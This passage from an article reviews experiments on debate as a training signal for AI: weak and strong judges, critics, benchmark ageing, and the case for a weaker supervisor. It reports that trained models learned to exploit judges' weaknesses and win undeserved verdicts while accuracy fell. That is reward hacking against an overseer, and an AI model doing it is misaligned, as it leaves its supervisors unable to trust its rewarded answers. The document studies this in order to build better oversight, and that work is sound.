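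The result with the weak judge is tentative because it comes from a single random seed and because the researchers put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* criticises the choice of problems. Qwen3-30B had nearly mastered both solving MATH problems and checking solutions before training began. The paper suggests that this is why the researchers limited the debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. The limit gives the debaters room to improve, but some of what they learn may be how to do briefly what they could already do at length, which is a less interesting skill than solving new problems.

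### Training on problems that neither side has mastered

The Google DeepMind team behind that criticism chose harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about 67% of them and was not trained. The model being trained was a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. It started slightly weaker than the judge and soon overtook it, so the capability gap emerged during the experiment.

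One model learned to act as both proposer and critic. The proposer's reward was the fraction of eight separate judge votes that approved its solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining fraction. The team limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words because the critic won almost every debate when there was no limit.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
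| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the performance gap between training on unaided verdicts and training on the answer key. The gain is two points and the gap is less than five, so small errors in the scores would change the percentage a lot. If the true score for training on the answer key were 75.9%, the lower end of the paper's range, the share would be 66%. The paper also acknowledges that it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

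The results after the peak are better evidence for debate. When the judge worked alone, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell and the verdicts became less reliable. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. In both teams' experiments, models learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses and win verdicts their arguments didn't merit. On tasks without an answer key, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there, so sustaining accuracy is more valuable than gaining two extra points.

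#### Weakening the judge

The DeepMind team then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems alone. They compared training with no critic, with a critique, and with a critique followed by a reply from the proposer.

The weakened judge's verdicts were least reliable with no critic, more reliable with a critique, and most reliable with both a critique and a reply. The trained model's accuracy rose in the same order. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched what the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone. The normal judge gained nothing from the reply.

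This may help explain why extra rounds have made so little difference elsewhere, including in Elasky and colleagues' work, where the critic's opening statement produced nearly all the benefit. A judge who can work through a solution may need only a hint about where to look, while one who can't may need the proposer's answer to tell whether the hint was any good. An experiment on extra rounds should therefore include a judge weak enough to need them.

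Limiting a judge's reasoning leaves its factual knowledge unchanged, so comparing it with the normal judge isolates the effect of reasoning. But the limit also removes some of the ability the judge needs to check an argument. The limited judge's verdicts were worse than the normal judge's under the same two-turn format, and a stricter limit might have made the judge useless.

A further test shows that a capable critic can still fail to help. The team held the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, using the answer key. The critic learned to label solutions fairly well when rewarded for correct labels, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The team suggests that the judge may be too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. The critic's advantage therefore sets an upper limit on the benefit of debate, and the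 judge determines how much of that benefit debate achieves.

### How quickly a set of problems ages

A capability gap can close within a year because new models improve at the problems. When Chollet and colleagues introduced *ARC-AGI-2* in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, so two copies of o3 debating a puzzle would almost never have known the answer. In a May 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, the debaters solved just over 60% of the puzzles and the judges solved 12.5% and 28.8%, so the judges had plenty to learn. By July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

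The scores come from different test conditions, so small differences between them mean little. But over 14 months, scores rose so much that puzzles once too hard for the best debaters became too easy for the best judges.

The first version of ARC-AGI also became too easy. It was the harder of the two sets in the February study, but the same researchers had dropped it by June. *When does debate help a weak judge?* lists it with two other sets of logic puzzles and a programming test as tasks on which their models made hardly any mistakes, apart from those caused by errors in the answer key.

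An old pairing still works as long as both models remain available. An experimenter could still use Gemini 3 Flash to judge ARC-AGI-2 debates and find the same gap. But the results would be less informative about current systems, and newer debaters would change the pairing. Anyone reusing a set of problems should remeasure how well both sides can check solutions, because earlier figures apply only to the models tested.

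### Whether the judge should be weaker at all

A weak model may misjudge a debate in ways that a person wouldn't. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* accepts this objection because its judge was so similar to its debaters. When Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to people and models, people improved while several models got worse, which also suggests caution.

Elasky and colleagues drew every pairing from a single family of models. A reader of their post pointed out that this could exaggerate the benefit of debate, because a judge might find a related model's arguments unusually easy to follow. It could also hide some of the benefit, because the critic might overlook the same errors as the judge. The researchers thought shared blind spots were more likely and planned to test pairs from different families.

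The DeepMind team replies that the supervisor in practice may be a weaker model. Developers could use each generation of models to judge the next, and an experiment with two related models would then reproduce the intended use. This is a fair defence of the experiments as tests of AI supervising AI, but it doesn't make them good evidence about human judges. The reply also assumes that the gap between successive generations stays small enough for the older model to follow the argument.

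Developers might also use their strongest models as judges, which would make weak judges irrelevant. The researchers who ran the MATH experiment have moved towards this view. Developers who believe their newest models are at least as well aligned as older ones have little reason to choose a less capable judge. But the researchers still see a reason to study weaker judges. People can be confident in a strong judge only on tasks where they can settle the final points of dispute themselves and so correct its training. On harder tasks, they would be relying on its good behaviour carrying over. The researchers therefore want experiments with and without a capability gap between debater and judge, and suggest that studies of people judging difficult debates may be the better way to learn about human oversight.

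The Qwen judge swap suggests that using a weaker judge need not reduce accuracy much. With the original instructions, the 35B judge scored 0.833 after a debate, while the 122B judge scored 0.837 with the same debates and 0.805 with consultancy. If people have better reasons to trust the smaller model, they could let it judge and lose very little accuracy. However, the critic in these debates was free to give its own assessment, and the result could differ with a critic trained to win.
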